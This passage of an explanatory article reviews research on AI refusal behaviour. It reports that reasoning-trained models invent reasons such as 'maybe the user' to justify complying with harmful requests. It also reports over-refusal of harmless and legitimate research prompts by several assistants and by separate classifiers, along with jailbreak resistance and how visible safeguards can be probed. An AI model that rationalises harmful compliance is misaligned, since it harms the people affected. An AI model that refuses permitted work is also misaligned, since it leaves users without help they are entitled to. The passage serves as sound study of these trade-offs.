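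Before the reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. These rates include some mild cases, because the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Invented reasons appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The pattern occurred in several model families, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and after both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning.

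The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the cases with invented reasons, the reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

To test whether the invented reasons mattered, the researchers stopped the model s1.1-7B at a sentence containing one and had it write a replacement that gave no such reason, keeping all the earlier text the same. They then measured the model's activations along two directions, one associated with compliance and one with judging a request harmful. Sentences with an invented reason raised activation along the compliance direction by 3.1 on average and lowered it along the harmfulness direction by 2.9, while the replacements changed each by 0.2 or less. Adding the harmfulness direction back after a sentence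 with an invented reason made the model refuse more often.

A reason that the model invents has no value as evidence. In the earlier example, the model could imagine a security professional behind any request for card details, so imagining one should not change its estimate of the risk. But once the model writes that thought into the text, it continues from it much as it would from a claim by the user.

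The mathematics training did not teach these excuses directly, since the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 contained none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user". The model had presumably learned earlier how people justify a doubtful request, possibly from human writing, and the new training made it more inclined to look for a way to finish the task.

Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 problems plus only 50 examples of reasoning about whether a request breaks a safety policy. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Around 37% of its safe replies still contained an invented reason, but the model refused anyway. The training had made it less compliant overall without removing the habit of inventing reasons. These results come mostly from direct requests, so they don't show that 50 examples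 would also protect a model from a user who supplies a false reason.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained to refuse everything would be safe from jailbreaks, so a refusal rate for harmful requests means little without a rate for harmless ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) measured both rates in August 2026 by sending six assistants 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The table gives the refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful and one set of harmful prompts. For Claude Opus 5, the second row also counts requests that a separate classifier blocked.

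| Model | Harmless (OR-Bench-Hard) | Harmless (FalseReject) | Harmful (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model alone | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

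Models that refuse more harmful requests mostly refuse more harmless ones too, but the trade-off varies between models. Gemini 3 Flash refused about as many harmful requests as Haiku 4.5 and far fewer harmless ones. Easier tests, such as XSTest, which Irpan and colleagues used, no longer distinguish between current models. All six models tested refused under 3% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

These refusals depend heavily on what the user wants to receive. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide usable material, such as instructions or code, and asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. In 263 of them, the model answered every time. Stating a good purpose made no such difference. In Jordan's versions of the same requests, Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of those that would benefit other people and 76.5% of those that would benefit only the asker, a gap well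 within chance. This protects the model from people who invent a good cause, but it also means that having a real one doesn't help.

Context that should be irrelevant still has large effects. Jordan asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either directly or after the model had refused a more extreme version of the same question. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after the refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The 60 questions were harmless and the final request was identical in both conditions, so at least one of these models was responding to something other than risk.

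Scientists meet the same problem in their work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three research prompts about protein design. The three prompts in a set describe the same task, but the target protein carries a low, intermediate or high biological risk. In May 2026, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts. To measure how well a model tells the risks apart, they used Youden's J:

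J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of low-risk prompts refused.

A model that refuses 95% of the high-risk prompts and 90% of the low-risk ones has a J of only 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 2% has a J of 0.78. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting high-risk prompts. However, all the prompts describe legitimate research, so J measures whether a model distinguishes levels of risk. A researcher working on a treatment might reasonably want help with all three.

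Weidener and colleagues also varied the developer's instructions at the start of the input. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. This consistency does not by itself show that the Claude models resist misleading wording, because Claude models were also far more likely than others to refuse these prompts, and a model that refuses nearly all prompts will be consistent whether or not it judges them well.

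Developers can train against both kinds of error at once. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies to harmless prompts for general helpfulness and for not refusing, then averages the two scores. Its judge grades how strongly each reply refuses on a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a reply that rejects even the safe parts of a request and lectures the user. This lets training discourage vague half-answers as well as outright refusals.

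### Current assistants and separate classifiers

The largest recent gain that a developer has reported is in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model also resists jailbreaks better in longer interactions, and that the company retests it against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. The model itself has improved a great deal on known wordings, but a fixed set of tests can't measure resistance to wordings that nobody has tried yet.

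Anthropic's system cards, its safety reports on new models, describe uneven progress. On coding tasks related to cyberattacks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. Jordan's results agree when counting only the refusals that the model writes itself. However, the classifier caused half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests, and when those are included, Opus 5 refused more than three times as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts as Gemini 3 Flash.

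A classifier of this kind is a separate system that checks a conversation and can block it regardless of the main model's reply, which gives a developer a second chance to catch a harmful request. If a model answers 8.5% of harmful requests and an independent classifier misses a tenth of those, only 0.85% get through. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because wording that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past the classifier. Mistakes on harmless requests also add up. If the model refuses 1% of them and the classifier blocks 2% of the rest, almost 3% of harmless requests go unanswered.

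*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, explains that the two are the same model and that only Fable has classifiers, so comparing them shows the difference that classifiers make. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also says the classifiers will still block some harmless uses, though fewer than when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic judged its cybersecurity safeguards for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

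Independent testers found a substantial drawback to these safeguards, which caused many refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Its safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and the system switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 mid-task. Vals AI, another tester, reported that nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity were refused.

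Anthropic at first kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users, and later called this the wrong choice. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard and learn to work around it. Keeping it robust therefore means blocking more harmless requests until the classifiers improve. As with the copied profession, people who know which signals a system relies on can imitate the safe ones, and some honest users are refused as a result.

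Evidence from outside the prompt is harder to imitate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. Suppose such a flag, perhaps based on an account's history, applies to half of harmful users and 1% of honest ones. If one user in 1,000 is harmful, then about 1 in 21 flagged users and 1 in 2,000 of the rest are harmful. The model can therefore be stricter with flagged users and more generous with the others, whatever profession they mention. But about 95% of flagged users would still be honest, and they would need some other way to show it.
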